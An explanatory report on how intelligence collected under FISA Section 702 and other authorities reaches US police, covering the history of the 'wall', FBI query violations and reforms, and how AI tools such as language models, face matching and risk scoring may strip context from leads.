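# How AI-derived leads pass from intelligence agencies to police, and who checks them

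## What separates intelligence work from police work in American law?

In the United States, police and intelligence agencies gather information under separate bodies of law. Police investigate crimes, and a judge usually has to approve their more intrusive searches beforehand. Intelligence agencies watch foreign governments, terrorist groups and other threats from abroad, under rules that allow broader collection and much more secrecy. The two kinds of work meet when an intelligence agency finds something useful to the police, such as a message that mentions a crime, and passes it on. A lead is information that starts or steers an investigation but that prosecutors do not offer in court.

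Machine-learning systems now rank, match, translate and summarise intelligence material, and their output can reach the police by the same route as an analyst's tip. Most of the rules for that route are older than the software, and many depend on how an agency obtained the material.

### The police track

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and searching a home, a phone or an email account normally requires a warrant. To get one, officers must show probable cause (facts that make it reasonably likely the search will turn up evidence of a particular crime) to a judge who has no part in the investigation, and describe the place they want to search and what they are looking for. Wiretaps face stricter rules under a 1968 statute known as Title III. Investigators must persuade the judge that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit an offence listed in the statute,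 that the tap will pick up conversations about it, and that ordinary methods would not work.

If charges follow, prosecutors have to hand material to the defence, the defence can ask the judge to throw out evidence the police obtained unlawfully, and officers answer questions under oath in open court. Police know that the prosecution can lose its case because of a bad search.

### The intelligence track

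Intelligence agencies rarely face that test, and they work under three main authorities. The broadest is Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, which covers most collection outside the United States. No court approves that collection, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, has examined counterterrorism work that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) do under the order. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* include a redacted study of one NSA system, XKEYSCORE.

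To intercept messages inside the United States, the agencies generally need authority under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The Act's original provisions require an order for each target. The government applies to the FISA Court, a panel of eleven federal judges who sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using the phone line or account in question. It does not have to show probable cause of a crime, as police must for a warrant. For U.S. persons (citizens, permanent residents, and certain American groups and companies), this difference is smaller than it looks. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA Court, noted in *In re Sealed Case* (2002) that a U.S. person counts as a foreign agent largely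 because of criminal conduct such as spying or terrorism.

Section 702 of FISA removes the requirement for an individual court order. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces it to the years after the September 11 attacks, when the Bush administration collected international communications without going to the FISA Court. After the programme became public in 2005, the administration sought the court's approval, and in 2007 the court decided that it would have to find probable cause for each target itself. Officials complained that this used up resources and left an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary fix that year and Section 702 in 2008.

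Under Section 702, the FISA Court approves a programme rather than individual targets. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, with procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what is collected, and the court approves it for up to a year. Agency staff then pick the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, and direct American phone and internet companies to help. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the director's office (ODNI) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets for 2025.

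Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026 after attempts to renew it failed (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Collection continues under a one-year certification that the FISA Court reportedly approved in March. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that transition rules keep this approval in force until it expires. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027.

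| | Police wiretap (Title III) | Individual FISA order | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A judge, for each wiretap | A FISA Court judge, for each target | The FISA Court, for the programme's procedures |
| What the government must show | Probable cause of a listed crime | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Procedures that confine targeting to foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, for foreign intelligence |
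| Longest term before renewal | 30 days | 90 days, if the target is a U.S. person | One year |
| Notice | To the target, after the order ends | Only if the government means to use the material in a trial or other official proceeding | As for an individual FISA order |

### An American who emails a target

Suppose Dana, an American who imports furniture in Ohio, writes often to a supplier in Istanbul. NSA analysts suspect that the supplier also brokers weapons parts, so they make him a Section 702 target and direct his American email company to turn over his messages. The NSA therefore also gets the emails Dana sent him. This is called incidental collection because Dana was not the target, but it is foreseeable, since anyone's inbox contains other people's messages. The NSA could not have used Section 702 to target Dana directly, because the law forbids targeting a U.S. person. To do that,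 it would have needed an individual order and probable cause that Dana was working for a foreign power.

Messages collected under Section 702 include Americans' discussions of politics, religion, money and health, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The Brennan Center, a law institute that wants tighter limits on this surveillance, quotes the finding in its briefing *PCLOB Endorses Reforms to FISA Section 702* (2023).

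The agency now holds Dana's messages lawfully, but they are unminimized, which means nobody has decided whether they contain foreign intelligence or whether the agency may keep them. Minimization rules approved by the FISA Court govern what the agency does next. If an analyst writes a report about the supplier, the rules generally require the analyst to replace Dana's name with "a U.S. person" unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. Officials who receive the report can ask for the name if they show a need to know it.

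Now suppose one email shows that Dana gave customs a false value for a shipment of chairs. The false value has nothing to do with weapons. FISA's minimization rules mostly protect privacy, but they also let the agencies keep evidence of a crime and pass it on for law enforcement purposes. A 1978 House report, which the Court of Review quoted, accepted that this could include evidence of a serious crime with no link to intelligence.

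If the FBI has received the supplier's messages, an agent interested in Dana for some other reason can also search the stored data for Dana's email address. This is called a U.S. person query. Critics call it a backdoor search because the agent would ordinarily need a warrant to get the same messages from Dana's email company. The government responds that it already holds the messages lawfully and is only searching its own files.

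In 2024, after a run of improper FBI searches, Congress tightened the rules. According to ODNI, FBI staff must now opt in to searching Section 702 data, write down a justification, and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve a U.S. person query first. No judge takes part in any of these steps. Staff may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet their duty to disclose material in litigation.

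### Why the FBI matters most

Four agencies receive unminimized Section 702 data: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, which pulls together terrorism intelligence from across the government. The CIA's founding statute denies it police powers, and the NSA and the counterterrorism center do not bring criminal cases. If staff at any of these three want someone arrested, they have to tell a law enforcement agency.

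The FBI is different because it is both an intelligence service and the country's main federal police force. It can hold the raw messages, open a criminal investigation and send its agents to testify, so information can pass from intelligence to police work inside one field office, with no transfer between agencies for an outsider to notice. In Section 702, Congress placed extra search restrictions on the FBI alone, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to the bureau's law enforcement role.

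### How the wall rose and fell

The FBI's intelligence and criminal investigators have not always been free to share information. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had repeatedly spied on Americans without warrants because of their political views. Congress passed FISA largely in response. The law required a senior official to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of any surveillance.

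A 1980 case, *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung*, pushed officials towards the view that that wording ruled out surveillance meant to put someone in prison. Before FISA existed, the government had bugged a suspected spy without a warrant. A federal appeals court allowed the evidence gathered before the investigation became "primarily" a criminal one, and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the rest. Other courts then applied this primary purpose test to FISA itself.

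In 1995 the Attorney General issued procedures that limited contact between the FBI's intelligence investigators and federal prosecutors. The procedures allowed a good deal of sharing, but Justice Department lawyers came to read them so narrowly that prosecutors could give the FBI no meaningful advice once anyone was considering a prosecution. This separation became known as "the wall."

The September 11 attacks led to the removal of the wall between intelligence and law enforcement. In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which changed the requirement that foreign intelligence be "the purpose" of FISA surveillance to "a significant purpose" and expressly allowed intelligence officers to consult law enforcement. In May 2002 the FISA Court tried to keep part of the wall. It barred law enforcement officials from recommending that FISA surveillance start, continue or expand, and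 required that a unit of Justice Department lawyers be invited to monitor meetings between the two sides. The government brought the first appeal in FISA's history, and in November the Court of Review reversed in *In re Sealed Case*.

Its main argument against the wall was that prosecuting a spy is one way of stopping him, so evidence of espionage is itself foreign intelligence. The 1978 Act had not required the government to keep prosecutors away from that evidence. After the 2001 amendment, prosecution could be the main aim of surveillance, as long as the government also had some real intelligence purpose.

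The judges did keep two limits. The FISA Court should refuse an application whose only purpose is to punish past crimes, and the government may not use FISA to investigate ordinary crimes unconnected to foreign threats. A bank robbery to fund a terrorist bomb would count as connected. But the judges also held that the FISA Court should judge the government's purpose by what senior officials certify, without probing which officials started the investigation, so a limit based on purpose depends heavily on the candour of the officials it binds.

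The court rejected the argument of civil liberties groups and defence lawyers that surveillance aimed mainly at prosecution needs an ordinary warrant, though it conceded that the constitutional question had "no definitive jurisprudential answer". It found FISA surveillance reasonable partly because the Act's requirements, if they fell short of a warrant's, "certainly come close". That reasoning fits individual FISA orders but does not transfer easily to Section 702, which came six years later and requires no probable cause finding for anyone. Section 702's defenders instead argue that its targets are foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect. That argument is good for the Istanbul supplier but weaker for Dana.

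The line between foreign threats and ordinary crime has also moved since 2002. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths, and in April 2025 the FISA Court approved a Section 702 certification for this kind of intelligence. Because police routinely investigate drug trafficking, an intelligence agency that lawfully collects on it will keep finding information that narcotics detectives want.

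### Leads and evidence

If prosecutors want to read the email about the chairs to a jury, the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General must approve the use of FISA material in a criminal case. The government must also notify Dana, whose lawyers can then challenge the surveillance before a judge.

Suppose instead that an FBI agent phones a customs office and suggests closely inspecting the next container from Istanbul. Customs officers can search cargo at the border without a warrant. They open the container, compare the goods with the paperwork, and find the false value themselves. The prosecutors offer the container and the paperwork as evidence, and the email that led to the search appears nowhere in the case.

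American law controls the use of intelligence as evidence far more tightly than its use as a lead, mostly because judges rule on what the parties present to them, and nobody presents a tip. A person who never learns of a lead also cannot object to it. Police may begin an inquiry on very little, such as an anonymous call or a newspaper story, since the stricter legal requirements apply later, at the search or the arrest.

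The duty to give notice covers evidence derived from surveillance as well as the intercepted messages, so in principle Dana should hear about the email even in the container case. In practice, the government initially decides whether the container counts as derived from the email.

ODNI counted six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use FISA information, up from two the year before. Most of the 349,823 surveillance targets are foreigners who will never be tried in an American court, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate the gap between intelligence collection and prosecution. The closest available count of leads is ODNI's figure for how many times the FBI opened an investigation of a U.S. person based on Section 702 material. That figure excludes tips that the FBI passes to a customs office or a city police department for those officers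 to pursue themselves.

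## Which AI tools run on intelligence data, and how do their results reach police?

The tip about Dana's container might come from an analyst who had read the email, or it might start with software that picked the email out of millions, translated it and ranked it as worth a look. Outsiders can learn something about the software that federal police agencies use, because the law makes those agencies publish lists of it. They know much less about software on classified networks, and claims about it vary in strength. Documented claims are supported by an official record, a court or a named official. Reported claims rest on press accounts of private dealings. Inferred claims follow from known facts, but nobody has confirmed them.

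### Language models on classified networks

A large language model is software, trained on vast amounts of text, that can summarise new text and answer questions about it. American intelligence and defence agencies have used one called Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed. Claude's maker, Anthropic, signed a contract with the department in July 2025, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes paperwork that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Each deal was worth up to $200 million, and military intelligence was among the uses.

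In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to a Pentagon announcement quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

David Imbordino, who heads the cybersecurity directorate at the NSA, a Defense Department agency, said in September 2026 that the NSA was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" of what it collects (Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants access to every model and says that NSA staff give the final approval on whether AI systems comply with the law (GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*). Neither official described a language model reading intercepted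 messages.

The closest evidence on Section 702 is a New York Times account quoted in *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance. Anthropic reportedly told the Pentagon that the NSA could use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but this doesn't show that the NSA has done so. If the FISA Court has examined AI in the Section 702 programme, its analysis is still classified, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. It is therefore a plausible inference, but not an established fact, that language models already process raw Section 702 messages.

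### The quarrel over Americans' data

Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans. The ban was only a contractual promise. The California court found that Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

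The courts have split over this. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge under a different statute in September. By then the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The NSA, however, was starting to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in about April, according to press accounts cited by the California court.

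The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Anthropic worried that existing law had not been written with AI in mind. The two positions are compatible if "surveillance of Americans" means only collection aimed at Americans, which would exclude both Dana's emails and records bought from a data broker. According to the Times account, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. So the reported dispute was over bought data, while both sides seem to have accepted the use of AI on FISA material, which contains Americans' actual messages.

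OpenAI made its own deal as Anthropic's collapsed, and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The deal allows "all lawful purposes" but says the department shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons. A clause added on 2 March extends this ban to deliberate tracking with bought personal data. Another clause allows use for domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts police work by the military, and other laws. OpenAI also runs its own safety software on the system and keeps staff with security clearances involved, so it has a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a breach.

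For someone in Dana's position, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" matter most. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* asks how they apply to incidental collection, and the published clauses do not answer that question. OpenAI says the department also affirmed that the NSA and other military intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract wording it published does not include that assurance. A contract with the Pentagon also does not bind the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department.

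### Data the government buys

Phone apps record where people go, and data brokers buy, pool and sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Agencies that buy such records argue that a purchase doesn't force anyone to hand over anything. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, and the NSA confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data (Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*). Senator Ron Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*, says FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed this year that the bureau buys Americans' location data.

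A typical location file holds device numbers, coordinates and times, but no names. However, a phone that is at one address at night and another on weekdays probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second, and property records can supply the name. An analyst could always do this for one phone. AI makes it easier to do for very many phones, and to add browsing history and known associates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of this, and Wyden read the warning to the Senate. Wyden had also asked several AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse bulk data on Americans, and none denied it. That is some evidence of what the products can do, but it remains an inference that an agency has used a language model this way.

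### What the police side has published

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their non-classified, non-sensitive AI uses, according to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). Software that works directly on Section 702 messages would probably never appear in them, so readers can learn more from the inventories about the agencies that receive leads than about those that send them.

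In January 2026 the Justice Department published a list of 315 AI uses. The FBI accounted for 50, up from 19 a year earlier, and 27 of the 50 were for law enforcement (FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*). By August the bureau's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, had counted 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Timing explains at least some of the gap, since the FBI says its newer approvals will appear in the next inventory. But the department also concedes it withheld some information (FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*).

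Several of the listed tools produce or sort leads. The descriptions come from the inventories and from FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*. ICE and CBP are the Department of Homeland Security's immigration and border agencies, and Palantir is a data-analysis company.

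| Tool | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint lead value probability | FBI | Helps prioritise incoming tips |
| Face-matching systems | FBI | Suggest possible identities for investigators to check |
| Airline travel intelligence | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Flags "atypical" routes and passenger movements |
| Clearview AI | U.S. Marshals Service | Compares a face with billions of images scraped from the internet |
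| Tip-line system (Palantir) | ICE | Summarises and sorts tips in any language |
| ELITE (Palantir) | ICE | Extracts addresses from records to build leads |
| Mobile Fortify | ICE and CBP | Compares faces and fingerprints with government records |

The entries contain little about checks, and the entry for one FBI tool describes its output only as "text". None of the FBI's nine deployed "high-impact" tools had completed the required risk management steps by January, and the Justice Department missed the April deadline for them. The government calls a use high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so an agency could argue that a lead is not a principal basis for a decision. DHS AI Explorer's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* shows that Homeland Security at first presumed ELITE was high-impact and then decided it was not.

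### What the software does, and what drops out

**Semantic search.** An ordinary search looks for exact words. A semantic search converts each message into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and returns the closest messages. An analyst who asks about undeclared goods could get Dana's email without typing Dana's name, even if the email doesn't contain the phrase "undeclared goods". Just Security points out that the audit trail for searches about Americans depends on somebody entering an identifier. Whether the law treats a search like this one as a U.S. person query is a separate question. The software returns the closest messages even when none is very close. Someone who receives only the email cannot see how close the match was, what the analyst asked, or which messages ranked just below it.

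**Translation and summary.** In Turkish, *o* can mean he, she or it, and *parça* can be a piece of furniture or a machine component. If a supplier writes that *o* will bring the *parça*, the English translation could be "he will bring the component" or "she will bring the piece". The officer who gets the English sees no sign that the Turkish was ambiguous. A summary can lose more, such as a joke, a doubt or the fact that the writer was quoting someone else. Language models also produce false statements that sound confident, and may answer the same question differently the next time. Without the original message and a saved copy of the output, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

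**Linking records to one person.** Record-linking software compares names, birth dates, phone numbers and addresses to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. ELITE does something similar with addresses. According to Tech Policy Press, which relies on a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media, it gives each address a "confidence score" and draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. If only the address is copied into a police file, it looks certain, and officers can't see the other possible addresses or whether the information came from a health agency.

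**Network analysis** maps who is in contact with whom. In the bulk phone-records programme it ran until 2015, the NSA could at first follow calls up to three steps out from a suspect's number. If every phone had been in touch with 40 others, and none of the lists overlapped, the third step would reach 64,000 phones. "Linked to a suspected arms broker" could describe any of their owners, as well as a customer who buys chairs from the broker. An investigator would most need to know the number of steps and the reason for the contact, but a short tip can easily leave out both.

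**Face matching.** The software turns a face into numbers, compares them with those of stored faces, and returns the most similar ones in order. Someone has to set the score below which it returns nobody. If the person in the photo is missing from the database, a loosely set system will still offer a stranger. A tip containing only the top name leaves out the score, the runners-up and the quality of the photo. The Justice Department says that officers must corroborate every Clearview lead before acting on it. That rule helps only if the receiving officer knows the name came from Clearview. (How often such matches are wrong, and what police have done with them, is a subject of its own.)

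A risk-scoring tool learns from past cases and assigns a number to a new one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one traveller in 1,000 is a smuggler, and that a tool flags 90 percent of smugglers and 5 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 travellers it would flag 90 smugglers and 4,995 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be right. An officer who hears only that the system flagged someone cannot work this out. Just Security argues that threat predictions are an even bigger problem, because when a flagged person never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the tool was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

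All six kinds of tool can also separate a finding from its legal restrictions. FISA material passed on for law enforcement must carry a statement of the Attorney General's approval rule, which also covers anything derived from that material. If a model writes one paragraph on Dana from an intercepted email, a bought location file and a customs database, nothing in the paragraph shows which sentence needs that statement unless someone has designed the system to track sources.

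Intelligence agencies' finished reports must identify where each claim came from, describe how good the sources are and separate fact from inference. These standards don't cover a phone call to a field office. A Just Security article expresses doubt that language models can meet the standards at all. That seems too strong, because a tool that retrieves documents and cites them could attach a source to each sentence. The article accepts that such tools exist, but says that they are unproven in this setting and that the government has not disclosed whether it uses them.

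Human analysts also leave things out of tips, but an investigator can call the analyst and ask what else the message might have meant. The call will not help much if the analyst saw only the model's summary.

### Four routes to the police

The oldest route is a written report or tip. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego phone number had been in indirect contact with a number linked to extremists in Somalia. The agency had found the connection by fairly simple chaining of its bulk phone records. The FBI had earlier closed an inquiry into the San Diego number's user, a taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin. After the tip it opened a new one, and in 2013 a jury convicted him of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. Nobody has documented a language model producing such a tip.

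An agency that does both intelligence and police work, such as the FBI, doesn't need a tip because its own staff can search the data. Wyden says the FBI ran over a third more searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications in 2025 than in 2024. The rules are looser for data collected under Executive Order 12333, where, according to Just Security, the FBI has no specific rules for searches about Americans, only a general duty to have a valid purpose and obey the law. The searches are documented, but it is an inference that FBI staff use language models to run them.

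The FBI leads the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which put federal agents on the same team as local police officers with security clearances. In 2011 Russian intelligence warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, and the Boston task force looked into him and closed the matter. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. The city's police commissioner testified that nobody had told his department about the warning, although several of its officers sat on the task force. The FBI replied that those officers had access to the shared database. So a lead can be available to local police without any of them noticing it. Software that searched the database for them might fix that, but it would also make it harder to tell who passed what to whom. Fusion centers, the state and local offices where agencies pool information, raise similar problems.

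The fourth route is a purchase. Palantir supplies the military's Maven system, ICE's ELITE and tip-line software, and a case-management tool for federal prosecutors. These sales are documented, but a shared supplier does not imply shared data, and nobody has shown that military intelligence reached ICE's system through Palantir. Bought data is a stronger example. According to Wyden, the FBI, ICE, CBP and the Pentagon can all buy Americans' location records from brokers. An intelligence analyst and a detective could buy the same file, run similar software on it and identify the same phone, without any transfer between them that a supervisor could approve or an auditor could find. An agency that first noticed someone in classified material could also buy that person's location history and present the purchase as the start of its investigation. This last possibility is an inference, but agencies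 have disguised the origin of leads before.

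## What went wrong when the FBI searched Section 702 data?

The FBI's searches of its own Section 702 data are the best-documented route from intelligence to police work. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the searches and must report every violation they find to the FISA Court, and the government has published many of the court's opinions with redactions. In 2024 Congress also ordered a review by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) examines the year from 20 April 2024 and recounts earlier events.

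The FBI receives and can search messages only for targets relevant to a full national security investigation, about 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024. Each search must also meet a legal test called the query standard, which requires the person searching to be looking for foreign intelligence, to have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and to choose terms that avoid pulling in unrelated material. Until 2024, FBI staff could also search for evidence of a crime, which no other agency could do.

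An agent could therefore search for Dana's email address if there was evidence that Dana was shipping weapons parts for the Istanbul supplier, but not just to see whether the files held anything bad about Dana.

### One decision, thousands of searches

For several years after 2008, the auditors found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, and they attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the query standard. Some staff were vetting whole groups of people for damaging information, with one reason for the entire group and no facts about each person.

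A tool in one FBI database let a user run a long list of search terms as a batch job under one justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. Audits traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021.

In October 2018 the FISA Court granted only part of the government's yearly request to renew Section 702 surveillance, according to the ruling published in The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers*. The court found that the FBI's procedures, as staff carried them out, violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. It also objected that the FBI, unlike the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not require staff to write down why they were searching the data for an American.

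In 2019, the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to mark whether each search term belonged to a U.S. person. If it did, the software hid the contents of any messages until the user gave a reason. But users could pick the reason from a menu of common ones, and the court later doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts.

The most notorious searches came after this fix. In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff ran a batch of searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and searched for suspected participants in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. They also searched for members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The analyst behind the donor search believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Government lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence, according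 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court)'s *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022).

Police had an ordinary reason to take an interest in some of these people, since somebody who broke into the Capitol had probably committed a crime. But the searches weren't based on specific facts suggesting that a foreign target's messages would contain intelligence, or evidence of a crime, about the person. Since 2018, Congress had also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only for evidence of a crime, but the FBI never applied for one. When the government reported that staff had run no such searches about Americans in a three-month period, the court said the claim "strains credulity".

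Other improper searches were accidents. Until 2021 the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, because the designers wanted to reduce the risk of missing a threat. Some staff searched Americans' messages without knowing it.

### The repairs, and what Congress added

Between 2021 and 2023 the FBI made several changes, some under pressure from the court and some on orders from the Justice Department's leadership.

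| Problem | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Systems searched Section 702 data by default | Staff must opt in | June and August 2021 |
| One decision could launch thousands of searches | A lawyer must approve batch jobs of 100 or more searches, and later all batch jobs | June 2021, September 2023 |
| Staff chose stock reasons from a menu | Staff must write out the facts themselves | Autumn 2021 |
| Staff searched for politicians and journalists without senior approval | The Deputy Director must approve | March 2022 |
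| Members of Congress asked what consequences, if any, offenders faced | Penalties rise with repeated negligence | June 2023 |
| Staff found ways to read results without giving a reason | Staff must give the reason before the search runs | September 2023 |

Compliance improved. According to the Inspector General, about 9.4 percent of the searches that auditors reviewed in 2021 failed the query standard, compared with 3.1 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. The court's opinions showed a less steady decline, with failure rates of 1.8 percent in April 2023, 4.2 percent a year later and 1.1 percent in September 2024. Auditors visited different offices each time, and one office with many failures can raise the average. In 2023 the judge welcomed the improvement but warned that the auditors saw only a fraction of the searches and could have missed serious violations.

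The 2024 reauthorization act, known as RISAA, wrote most of these changes into law and extended the prior approval requirement to every U.S. person query. The FBI has let only lawyers give this approval. The Justice Department had to audit every such query within 180 days, but the act set that requirement to expire by 20 April 2026. If staff search for a member of Congress, the FBI must generally tell that member and the congressional leadership.

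RISAA bans searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, so an agent could not search for Dana's emails just to prove the customs fraud. An agent who also had good reason to expect foreign intelligence in them could run the search, because the ban covers only searches with no intelligence purpose. To enforce the ban, FBI software requires users to state their purpose and blocks the search if they choose evidence of a crime. This stops honest mistakes, but a user who gives the wrong purpose can still run the search, and an auditor would then have to spot the problem from the written reason.

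The court read the new restrictions as covering only data collected under certifications from 2024 onwards, as ODNI explained when it released the September 2024 opinion. FBI staff must also follow them for older data, but only because the FBI's own court-approved procedures require it.

### Why the yearly counts are hard to compare

The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November. The first five figures in the table below are ODNI statistics reproduced by the Inspector General. The last comes from a letter the FBI sent to two senators in March, described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

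| Year ending in November | U.S. person queries by the FBI | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Systems searched Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Batch jobs in one cyber investigation caused most of the rise |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year in which staff had to opt in |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties began in June, stricter batch rules in September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers had to approve each query from April; the count leaves out searches made with a filtering tool |
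| 2025 | 7,413 | The count leaves out at least some filter searches |

FBI searches for Americans' information became much rarer between 2021 and 2024, but the drop of more than 99 percent in the table does not mean that intrusions on Americans fell by the same amount. Before staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, the counts included searches by people who did not know they were searching it. The 2021 figure is also large mainly because of one investigation, into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure.

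ODNI also changed its counting method. It first put the 2021 figure at up to 3.4 million, then lowered it to 2.96 million when it began counting a repeated search term only once. The Inspector General's total of 9,089 U.S. person queries for the year from April 2024 still includes repeats, which helps explain why it is much higher than ODNI's 5,518 for an overlapping year. Both totals can include the same person more than once, since an American with two email addresses and a phone could account for three search terms.

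All the figures also depend on staff labelling their searches correctly. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches. In over 90 percent of them, staff had failed to mark an American's name or address as belonging to a U.S. person, which leaves the search out of the count. The problem has since shrunk. In the year the Inspector General reviewed, auditors checked searches that staff had labelled as not involving Americans and found this mistake in 66 of them, or 0.6 percent. One employee using old guidance had made 37 of those mistakes.

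Most searches return no Section 702 information. According to the FBI's letter, 38 percent returned some in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, counting those that returned only a record of who had emailed whom. If those percentages apply to the yearly totals, about 2,100 searches returned something in each year, even though the FBI ran about a third more searches in 2025.

These counts cover only FBI searches, so they don't measure how often intelligence on Americans reaches criminal investigators. For example, the FBI is not allowed to search the raw messages that the NSA collects under the newer Section 702 certification for drug trafficking. But the NSA and the CIA may pass evidence of Americans' drug offences to the FBI and other law enforcement agencies, and FBI search counts would not include that.

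### Have the FBI's searches become too rare?

The Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be carrying out the widespread improper searches that were "pervasive just a few years ago". Auditors found that 127 of the 9,089 U.S. person queries in the review year broke the rules. Only 68 of these failed the query standard itself, and 37 of the 68 were typing errors, such as a misspelt email address, which fails automatically because the agent has no facts about it. In another 13 cases staff left out a limit that should have narrowed the search, and in 18 they did not have enough facts to meet the standard. Most of the remaining violations were missing approvals, and nearly half of those occurred in the first two months of the new rule.

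These are good results, but the Inspector General qualified them. The office relied on the National Security Division's decisions about individual searches instead of making its own. It also had only one year of data, too little to conclude that the problems were entirely over.

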